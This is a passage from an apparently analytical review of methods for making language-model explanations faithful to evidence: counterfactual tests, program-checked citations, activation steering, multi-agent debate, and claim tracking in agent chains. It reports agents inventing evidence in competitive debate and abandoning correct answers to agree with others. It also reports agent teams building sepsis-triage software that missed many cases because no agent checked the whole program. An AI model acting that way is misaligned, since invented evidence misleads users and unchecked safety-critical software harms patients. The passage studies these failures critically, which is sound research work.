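where i runs over the tokens of the word, j runs over the tokens of the answer, and aᵢⱼ is the influence of token i on token j.

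To measure faithfulness, Wang and Atanasova used a counterfactual test:

1. Insert one word into the question, either an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb.
2. Ask the model again, and keep the case only if its answer changes.
3. Search the explanation of the new answer for the inserted word. If the word is missing, count the explanation as unfaithful.

Suppose we ask a model whether "A woman is walking a dog" implies "A woman is with an animal", and it answers yes. When we change the first sentence to "A woman is walking a mechanical dog", it answers no. The word "mechanical" must have changed the answer, so an explanation of the "no" that doesn't mention it leaves out the cause.

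The experiment tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with 20 insertions per question. The insertion changed the answer in about 2% to 15% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For those cases, the table shows the share of explanations that did not contain the inserted word, averaged over the 12 model-dataset combinations.

| Explanation | Unfaithful |
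|---|---|
| First draft | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.74% |
| Free-text critique, three rounds | 47.58% |
| Words ranked by the model, three rounds | 37.23% |
| Words from integrated gradients, three rounds | 36.30% |
| Words from attention, three rounds | 36.02% |

Selecting the most typical of 20 sampled explanations is roughly the closest equivalent to a majority vote over paragraphs. A separate model turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method selects the explanation closest to the average. Compared with this method, free-text critique gave an unfaithfulness rate only two points lower after three rounds and slightly higher after one (50.64%), though it needed far fewer model calls. A single round of feedback with a list of important words identified from attention lowered the rate to 38.48%. By this measure, the content of the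 feedback mattered much more than the number of attempts.

### What mentioning a word shows

An explanation passes the test if it contains the inserted word, however it uses that word. "The woman may be walking the mechanical dog for a neighbour" would pass, even though it gives ownership as the reason. "A robot isn't an animal" gives the right reason but would fail because it uses different words. Using word lists as feedback may therefore raise scores on this test without making explanations more faithful, since the model is told to use particular words from the question and is then tested on whether it used one of the question's words.

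A list of words chosen at random could also lower the unfaithfulness rate. Suppose the question has 20 different words, the list contains five of them, and the reviser always uses every word on the list. The inserted word would be on the list a quarter of the time, so the rate would fall from 54.81% to about 41%, even though the list has no information about why the model changed its answer. With 50 different words in the question, the rate would fall only to about 49%. How much of the real improvement a random list would reproduce depends on the length of the questions, and Wang and Atanasova don't report testing one.

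They did vary the length of the list, and unfaithfulness kept falling as the list grew from one word to nine, with most of the improvement by the fifth word. This would happen if the most important words came first, but a longer list also has more chances to include the inserted word.

The length of the explanations is a less serious concern, because it can't account for the advantage of the lists. Explanations grew with every round as unfaithfulness fell, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word, but free-text critique produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

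All three ways of choosing words gave nearly the same result. Wang and Atanasova take the success of the model's own ranking as a sign that models can identify what matters to their answers, but an odd adjective in a simple sentence stands out to any reader, so a model could list it without knowing anything about its own reasoning. The first draft is open to the same objection as the sentence-writing task in *Self-Refine*, because the first prompt asks for a clear, complete and concise explanation but doesn't ask the model to mention the words that influenced it. Adding that request would make a fairer baseline.

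A stronger test would also insert words that leave the answer unchanged. If explanations mentioned those words nearly as often as the words that change it, the lists would be getting words mentioned without improving the account of the model's reasoning. Without that test, the fall from 54.81% to 36.02% shows only that explanations name a cause of the answer more often, not that they describe the model's reasoning better.

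The results also don't apply to faithfulness to the evidence, because an explanation can name every word that influenced the verdict and still add an invented detail. And the counterfactual test can't be used when the prompt supplies the verdict, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

### Citations checked by a program

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) replaces the critic with a program. A conventional optimiser picks the best one to three credit cards for a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The evidence is the optimiser's output, a set of typed records such as which card is best for a spending category or how much someone must spend to recover an annual fee.

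The model has to write its explanation as separate claims, and declare for each one its type and the records, names and numbers it relies on. The program then applies four checks, or gates:

- Every cited record exists.
- Every declared name is on a list of permitted cards, categories and currencies.
- Every declared number matches a permitted number character for character. (The integers 0 to 3 are always allowed.)
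- The claim cites the right type of record. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite a record of which card wins a category.

If any claim fails, the model gets the original prompt again with up to ten error messages, such as a note that a certain card is not permitted, and writes a new list of claims. The program keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims, and the user sees only the claims that passed.

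Gupta ran this on 150 combinations of spending profile and goal. "Survival" is the share of claims that pass all four gates.

| Model | Survival before repair | Survival after repair | Verified claims per explanation before | Verified claims per explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

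The rise in survival was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Claude, but not for Llama. A second repair pass, which Gupta tried only on Claude, added 0.77 points (95% confidence interval −1.22 to 2.81).

Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Going by the table, GPT-4o-mini made about 8.1 claims per explanation before repair and 6.2 afterwards. Its average explanation lost two failing claims but gained only 0.14 verified ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Claude and Llama lost significant numbers of verified claims. Gupta suggests that these models become more cautious and drop claims they can't support. The selection rule could have the same effect, because a shorter list tends to have fewer failing claims and can be selected even if it also has fewer verified ones.

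Claude's survival rate was 52.1%, but the claims that failed weren't necessarily false. After repair, all 841 of Claude's failing claims broke the rule about record types, and only one also had a number that wasn't allowed. The rule accounted for 97% of GPT-4o-mini's failing claims and 98.7% of Llama's. In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 claims that broke the rule cited a record of the wrong type, and the right record was usually available. The evidence as a whole may well support such a claim, even though the model cited the wrong record for it.

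The models also couldn't have known the rule in advance, because the first prompt shows the type of each record but not which type each kind of claim requires. They first learned this from the error messages. Putting the rule in the first prompt would have been fairer, as with the missing instruction in *Self-Refine*. Even so, the error messages helped Claude surprisingly little. Each one included the exact requirement, but Claude's number of failing claims fell only from 985 to 841.

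The number check can reject a correct statement too. One claim gave the right amounts for two cards but failed because the model had declared 6000.0 instead of the permitted 6000.00. The program can also pass a claim it should reject, because it reads only the declarations and not the sentence itself. It passed a claim that mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't on the list of names, because the model had declared no names or numbers to check.

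Gupta had three people check whether each of 25 claims used only items from the same lists of names and numbers. Their majority verdict matched the program's on only half of the claims, no better than chance. In a separate sample of 25 claims rejected for citing the wrong type of record, the majority agreed in 22 cases that the citation was unsuitable. The type rule therefore seems to catch real citation errors, but the program's verdicts on names and numbers don't reliably show whether the sentence is right.

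GPT-4o was no better as a substitute. It compared the verified text with an explanation from a model that had seen only a short summary of the recommendation, and chose whichever text came first in 83% of 300 comparisons. Swapping the order reversed its choice for 66% of the pairs, and in the remaining pairs it mostly preferred the explanation written from the summary. GPT-4o never saw the full evidence, so its preferences can't show which explanation was more faithful.

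For fact-checking, a program could compare names, dates, figures and quotations with S in much the same way. It would catch "Forum users credited Elon Musk", because Musk appears nowhere in PolitiFact's article. It would not catch "Edmunds spread the rumour and put the blame on Foxworthy", because both names are in the article and the error is in what the sentence says about them. Claude's results suggest that strong models already make few errors of the first kind when given a list of permitted names and numbers, so most of the remaining errors will need a reader to catch them.

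### Steering a model towards its verdict

REFLEX, which Kong and colleagues first posted in November 2025, changes a model's activations instead of using a critic. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally for each token as it writes. On REFLEX's two main datasets, the model is given only the claim and produces a verdict and an explanation from what it learned in training.

The method compares a model with a copy of itself that has been fine-tuned on human-written fact-checks. On some training claims the copy is right and the original wrong, and on others it is the reverse. For each group, Kong and colleagues train a simple classifier to separate the activations behind right and wrong verdicts, which gives a direction v in the space of activations. They then shift the activations h of the fine-tuned model along that direction as it writes:

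h′ = h + αv.

The multiplier α sets the strength and sign of the shift. The method uses the layer and multiplier that most increase the probability of the correct verdict. A final step removes passages whose activations point away from the chosen direction. These passages tend to be repetitive.

Kong and colleagues interpret the first group as improvements in reasoning style and the second as damage to factual knowledge. This is plausible, since fine-tuning on a small dataset probably teaches a model few new facts. But a verdict can also flip because the model has learned which labels are common in the dataset, and the method can't separate these causes.

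They object that in multi-agent loops, hallucinations can spread from one agent to another, retrieved evidence can introduce more of them, and every additional agent adds time. The point about time is clearly right, since with Z agents each claim needs at least Z calls, while a steered model needs one or two. The evidence for the other two points is weaker.

On RAW-FC, a dataset of claims from Snopes, REFLEX reached a macro-F1 of 64.99 for its verdicts with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. RAV, which uses three much larger Llama agents, reached 59.19. But RAV had no training on the task, and fine-tuning alone brought LLaMA-2 to 60.59. The gap may therefore reflect the value of training examples more than any harm from interaction between agents. The test set has only 200 claims, so REFLEX's score has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way. An evidence-retrieval method that the paper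 mentions only in an appendix scored almost the same, at 64.61.

The argument against evidence is also doubtful. When Kong and colleagues fine-tuned models to give only a verdict on RAW-FC, adding evidence raised LLaMA-2's score from 26.44 to 44.85 and Qwen3's from 41.67 to 63.17. They base their conclusion that evidence is often harmful partly on LLaMA-2's higher score (60.59) when trained on explanations without evidence. But that comparison removes evidence and adds explanations at the same time, and they report no model trained on both for this dataset. Qwen3 scored higher with evidence alone than with explanations alone.

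For faithfulness, REFLEX aims to produce an explanation that agrees with the model's predicted verdict, which would rule out calling a claim false and then arguing that it is true. REFLEX doesn't require any source to support the explanation, and the datasets without evidence have no S to compare it with.

The main measure is even further from what we mean by "faithful". GPT-3.5 received the claim, the true label and the model's output, and scored "misleadingness" from 1 to 5 according to whether the explanation was consistent with the true label. A fabricated explanation can get the best score if it supports the right verdict. Kong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and misleadingness, and take it as a sign that better explanations go with better verdicts. The scoring method itself produces some of this correlation, because an explanation that supports a wrong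 verdict will nearly always be inconsistent with the true label.

Even by this measure, steering had mixed effects. On RAW-FC, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 scored 1.90 (lower is better) and the paper's main steered version scored 1.79. Three other steered versions scored 1.91, 1.95 and 2.00, and the one that scored 2.00 had the best verdicts. Human ratings were more favourable. Ten students rated explanations of 30 claims, and the average misleadingness rating fell from 2.35 to 1.75.

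An explanation can agree with the verdict and still contradict itself, as in one of the paper's examples, which concerns the true claim that the actor Tom Hanks is related to the television host Fred Rogers. Before steering, Qwen3 wrote that Hanks's paternal grandmother was the sister of Rogers's paternal grandmother, Marion, and a few sentences later made Marion the mother of Rogers. After steering, it wrote that Hanks's mother was a first cousin of Rogers, once removed, and then quoted Hanks as recalling that his mother had called Rogers his great-great-uncle.

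Both versions began by wrongly placing Rogers's death in June 2020, with the world in mourning. The unsteered version then gave the correct date, February 2003, which the steered one left out. ChatGPT compared the two explanations twice, once in each order, and both times judged the steered one less misleading. Once, it called the new account of the family relationship clear and accurate.

The third dataset, AVeriTeC, is closer to our setting because the prompt included the evidence. On this dataset, the standard version of REFLEX changed macro-F1 by less than 0.2 points for both models. Misleadingness went from 1.21 to 1.18 for LLaMA-2 and from 1.10 to 1.11 for Qwen3. The scoring prompt again left out the evidence.

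## When discussion between agents corrects errors and when it spreads them

Kong and colleagues warn that hallucinations can spread from one agent to another, whereas methods such as MADR rely on agents correcting one another. Both can happen in the same discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that under simple assumptions the two effects cancel out on average, so a debate leaves each agent no more likely to be right than before. Their assumptions don't all hold for explanations, and the ones that fail suggest how a critique loop could do better.

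### Why a debate can end where it began

In the model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. In each round, it sees its neighbours' answers and adds one to the matching count for each. If its count for the right answer is α out of a total of n, and c of its m neighbours answer correctly, its new belief in the right answer is

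p′ = (α + c) / (n + m).

Suppose our agent has two neighbours, each with the same belief of 0.6. On average they contribute 1.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones, so the agent's expected belief is still (3 + 1.2) / (5 + 2) = 0.6. In a particular debate, the belief may rise to 0.71 if both neighbours are right or fall to 0.43 if both are wrong, but these changes balance out on average. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

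The result holds only when the neighbours' average belief equals the agent's own. (Choi and colleagues count the agent as one of its own neighbours, which doesn't affect the example.) If both neighbours had a belief of only 0.4, the agent's own belief would fall to 0.54 on average. The result also covers an agent that sees only its own earlier answers, a case Choi and colleagues compare to self-refinement.

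A majority vote can be right more often than any one agent. If five agents choose between two answers and each is independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the agents first see one another's answers and update their beliefs, a vote on their new answers is right only 67% of the time. Their average belief is unchanged, but they have all learned from the same five answers and now tend to be right or wrong together.

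Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven question-answering tests, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy when each agent receives all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

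For Qwen, voting beats two rounds of debate only because of a test of 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without that test, the two methods score almost the same (73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate). For Llama, voting stays ahead by about 2.5 points.

Some earlier evidence for debate may reflect how researchers extracted the answers. On school maths problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with the extraction method of Du and colleagues. When Choi and colleagues told agents to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

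The average accuracy of individual agents mostly stayed level between rounds, as the theory predicts, but there were exceptions. On formal logic questions, Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth.

Debate became much more accurate when Choi and colleagues stopped agents from abandoning right answers. Qwen then averaged 82.9% with five rounds of debate, but this method requires knowing the right answers in advance. They also tried two practical substitutes that favoured the majority's answer. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached the 76.9% accuracy of a simple vote.

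A critique loop should also protect the parts of a draft that are already right. It should keep each sentence unless a critique has shown a fault in it, and it should be able to return to the original draft if the revision is worse.

### Pressure to agree, and two ways to counter it

Debate can also do worse than the martingale predicts. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On commonsense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered accuracy in seven groups, by as much as 12 points. On maths problems, it raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. Each result comes from five samples of 100 questions, so the smaller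 changes could be due to chance.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reliably reduce changes from right to wrong.

An instruction to value accuracy may therefore not protect the only critic that notices an error. A safer design would have each critic list its objections before seeing anyone else's and would keep the original lists, much as the judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study had to lock their notes. The reviser would then still see an objection even if the critic later dropped it.

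Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the martingale result for ordinary debate but propose two ways around it. The first is to start with more varied answers. They sampled ten answers and picked five with as much variety as possible. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

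But a right answer at the start doesn't help unless the agents recognise it. Diversity alone beat voting on most of the tests, but on the full MMLU it scored over two points lower than voting for both models. In ordinary debates, the correlation between diversity and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

The second change gives more weight to confident answers. Suppose our agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds 0.9 for each right answer it sees and 0.5 for each wrong one, because right answers tend to come with more confidence. Its average belief then rises from 0.6 to about 0.63 in one round. If wrong answers came with more confidence, its belief would fall.

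Zhu and colleagues trained agents to give accurate confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use one another's scores. With both kinds of training, debate beat voting on all eight tests for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. But the voting agents apparently had none of this training, so a fairer comparison would hold a vote among the trained agents.

For critiques, variety means giving critics different tasks. One might check names and dates while another checks whether the conclusions follow. This should expose more real errors, but also produce more false alarms. Confidence scores could help the reviser choose between objections, provided someone has checked that high-confidence objections are right more often. This check would require explanations with human labels for each statement.

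### When the agents have evidence to read

The models discussed so far represent a debate as an exchange of answers that can be counted, but explanations don't come from a short list of possible answers. Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, in which agents debated summaries of 30 news articles. They reported the best agent's score in each round on ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The single-word score rose from 27.6 without debate to 28.3 after three rounds, while the score for longer matching sequences fell from 18.7 to 18.5.

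Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings may extend to open-ended text. But ROUGE measures word overlap, so it can't show whether debate made the summaries more faithful. For example, "Forum users credited Elon Musk" and "Forum users credited Fritz Edmunds" share most of their words, but only one is faithful to PolitiFact's article.

The same problem affects their suggestion that the theory could cover explanations by treating similar texts as agreeing. Two explanations can be very similar yet differ in the one name that matters. Critics could vote on separate statements instead, but voting lowers accuracy on statements they usually get wrong. If each of five independent critics has a 40% chance of being right about a statement, the majority has a 32% chance of being right.

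A more important difference is that agents can return to the evidence. The counting model gives an answer the same weight whether or not the agent supports it with a good reason. In a discussion, a critic can quote a passage that the other agents overlooked, and that quotation can matter more than several votes.

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. The evidence described lawmakers rejecting amendments to add such a duty, but it also quoted a duty already in the Act. When three agents voted, one noticed the existing duty, but the group still accepted the claim because of the rejected amendments. In a debate, the agent arguing against the claim quoted the Act, and the moderator correctly rejected the claim. The example was chosen to illustrate the method's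 benefits, so it doesn't show how often debate corrects such errors.

DebateCV assigns one debater to defend the claim and another to attack it, both using the same evidence. After each round, a moderator decides whether to continue, and when the debate ends, the moderator gives a verdict and a justification. The system was tested on 500 real-world claims with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used.

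| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 64.2% |
| Vote among three GPT-4o agents | 71.2% |
| Two GPT-4o agents cooperating | 75.2% |
| DebateCV, with GPT-4o as moderator | 75.8% |

Here an untrained debate did better than a vote, even though its debaters ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With 500 claims, its 4.6-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive. Cooperation did almost as well as debate, so the benefit may come from discussing the evidence rather than taking opposite sides.

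Debate led to too many neutral verdicts when the moderator was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the evidence came from an automatic search. The moderator wrongly chose "not enough evidence" for 9.4% of the claims with other labels, compared with 4.5% for a single prompt. The rates for wrongly choosing "conflicting evidence" were 26.2% and 12.6%. He and colleagues suggest that this happened because the moderator avoided contradicting either debater. The moderator also made more errors in longer debates, though these probably concerned harder claims.

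He and colleagues then trained the moderator on debates about other claims, which lowered the two rates to 2.0% and 1.5% and raised accuracy from 53.4% to 72.0%. A single model with ordinary training on the task reached 70.2%, so most of this improvement didn't require debate. The trained moderator also got 65.0% right when given no evidence, which suggests it had partly learned which verdicts were common in the dataset.

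The training may not have made the justifications more faithful. When the moderator had given a wrong verdict, another model received the correct one and wrote a justification for it. He and colleagues call these justifications factually grounded because people had supplied the evidence and the verdict. But a model can invent a bad argument for a correct verdict, and they scored only the verdicts in their experiments.

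The judge in a critique loop could similarly compromise between critics who disagree. If one critic calls a statement unsupported and another defends it, the compromise may only add a qualifier, like the "as of now" in the Foxworthy revision, without making the statement faithful. The judge should rule on each objection separately and quote the passage that decides it. Developers should also measure how often the judge gives a neutral ruling when the evidence is clear.

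### Debaters who compete, agree or collaborate

Whether an exchange adds information also depends on what the debaters are trying to achieve. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe this in terms of the judge's odds that a text contains an error. After reading a message, an ideal judge updates the odds by the rule

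new odds = old odds × P(message | error) / P(message | no error),

where both probabilities take into account what the judge already knows. If the odds are even and a critic is four times as likely to make an objection when the error is real, the new odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the critic would object either way, the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing. MADR's printed prompts ask for errors without mentioning that there may be none, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

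Chen and colleagues prove that debaters who only want to win can end up sending messages from which an ideal judge learns nothing. They also prove that removing disagreements to reach a consensus can never help such a judge and may hurt. They recommend collaboration, in which debaters try to add whatever true information is missing. Their proof that collaboration works better assumes that the debaters have this aim, and prompting them to adopt it doesn't guarantee that they will.

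Chen and colleagues tested all three kinds of debate on finding errors in GPT-4's responses. One task is close to ours, because GPT-4 had been asked whether evidence supported the claims in a sentence. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o-mini also serving as judge. The paper reports F1 and F2, which weight missed errors and false alarms differently. We can calculate the counts from these scores, and they fit a test with 85 faulty responses.

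| Method | Faulty responses found (of 85) | False alarms | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 75 | 38 | 82.8 |
| Llama alone | 78 | 40 | 85.2 |
| Competing debaters | 53 | 23 | 63.7 |
| Debaters seeking consensus | 79 | 43 | 85.5 |
| Collaborating debaters | 80 | 48 | 85.5 |

Competition was clearly harmful, missing 32 faulty responses. Collaboration found two more errors than Llama alone but raised eight more false alarms. With Llama as the judge, collaboration found 84 errors, again with 48 false alarms. F2 gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms, which makes sense if a person will review every flag, but less sense if a reviser acts on all of them.

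Over ten runs with random sampling, collaboration averaged an F2 of 85.1 on this task, compared with 83.4 for consensus and 82.3 for Llama alone. These gains are modest, and Chen and colleagues report only F2 for these runs, so we can't tell how many more false alarms collaboration produced.

The transcripts help explain the differences. Competing debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Those seeking consensus often repeated each other, and a strong agent sometimes gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. In the collaborative version, debaters have to support their points with quotations, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. A program checks that the quotations match the text exactly. If the two models agree at the start, there is no debate.

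The quotation check would stop a critic from citing a sentence that isn't in S, but like Gupta's program, it can't determine whether the quotation supports the point. MADR's rule of stopping as soon as the critics agree encourages the premature consensus that Chen and colleagues describe. A loop could instead stop after a fixed number of exchanges and pass any remaining disagreements to the reviser, along with each side's quotations.

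### How unsupported details accumulate

Agents can spread errors without arguing, because each one may accept and expand what it receives. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims from FEVER along a chain of five agents. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to write a concise "verified summary" for the next, although it could not verify anything.

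They split every summary into statements and used a small entailment model to count those that neither the original claim nor any evidence supported. The table shows the average share of these unsupported statements. In the tracked version, each agent received a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history, and had to pass that record on.

| Chain | After one agent | After five agents | After five agents, with tracking |
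|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 20.7% | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models | 6.0% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

When one model did every step, the share after the first agent was already about two thirds of its final value, so the additions came mainly from the initial rewriting. In the chain of different models, the share jumped from 14.8% to 46.6% at the fourth step, where Mistral 7B took over. This doesn't show that mixing models is harmful, because the jump came with one particular model and Cao and Dou tested only one order of models.

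The measure may also exaggerate the problem. It would count an agent's note that it could not verify the claim as an unsupported statement, although such a note is a useful warning. The wording of the task may have encouraged additions, because a model that has to produce a "verified" summary may make up a verification.

Tracking worked very well, but Cao and Dou did not test the output format separately from the information about sources, so we don't know which part was responsible. The agents had to return the claim in its own field of a structured record, which may have led them to copy it instead of rewriting it. For the first three steps of the mixed chain, every output had the same meaning as the original claim.

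Tracking also doesn't correct anything. An unsupported claim reaches the end of the chain nearly unchanged and still unsupported, though its label should make readers cautious. A critique loop could attach a supporting passage from S to each statement in the draft and mark statements for which it finds none. Critics and revisers should also receive S itself rather than another agent's summary, and compare every revision with S rather than with the previous draft. Otherwise, an invented detail that survives one round can become the basis for the next.

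### Who checks the final text

A team can also miss errors because each agent leaves the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose what to sacrifice.

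Using a more capable model doesn't guarantee a safer team of agents. When a team of Mythos Preview agents built software to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent built it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

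Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, discover that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across all models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they statistically accounted for 84% of the original difference.

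This does not prove causation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to the number of cases each program had missed. That may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The document alone hardly affected how often teams tested the program, though it seems to have made the agents more cautious. The same combination worked best for Opus 4.1 in writing consulting proposals, which a language model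 scored for ethics.

These tasks test how agents balance competing goals, not whether their statements match a source, and they used only Claude models. Still, MADR has a similar gap, because no agent is responsible for the final explanation. Adding more critics wouldn't necessarily fix this, since peer review didn't reliably help the teams of programmers.

A critique loop could instead assign one agent to compare every statement in the final explanation with S. That agent would need a written standard for what counts as supported, and the authority to correct any sentence or restore the original draft. Nobody appears to have tested such a checker on explanations of verdicts, and its usefulness would be limited by how well it recognises unsupported statements.
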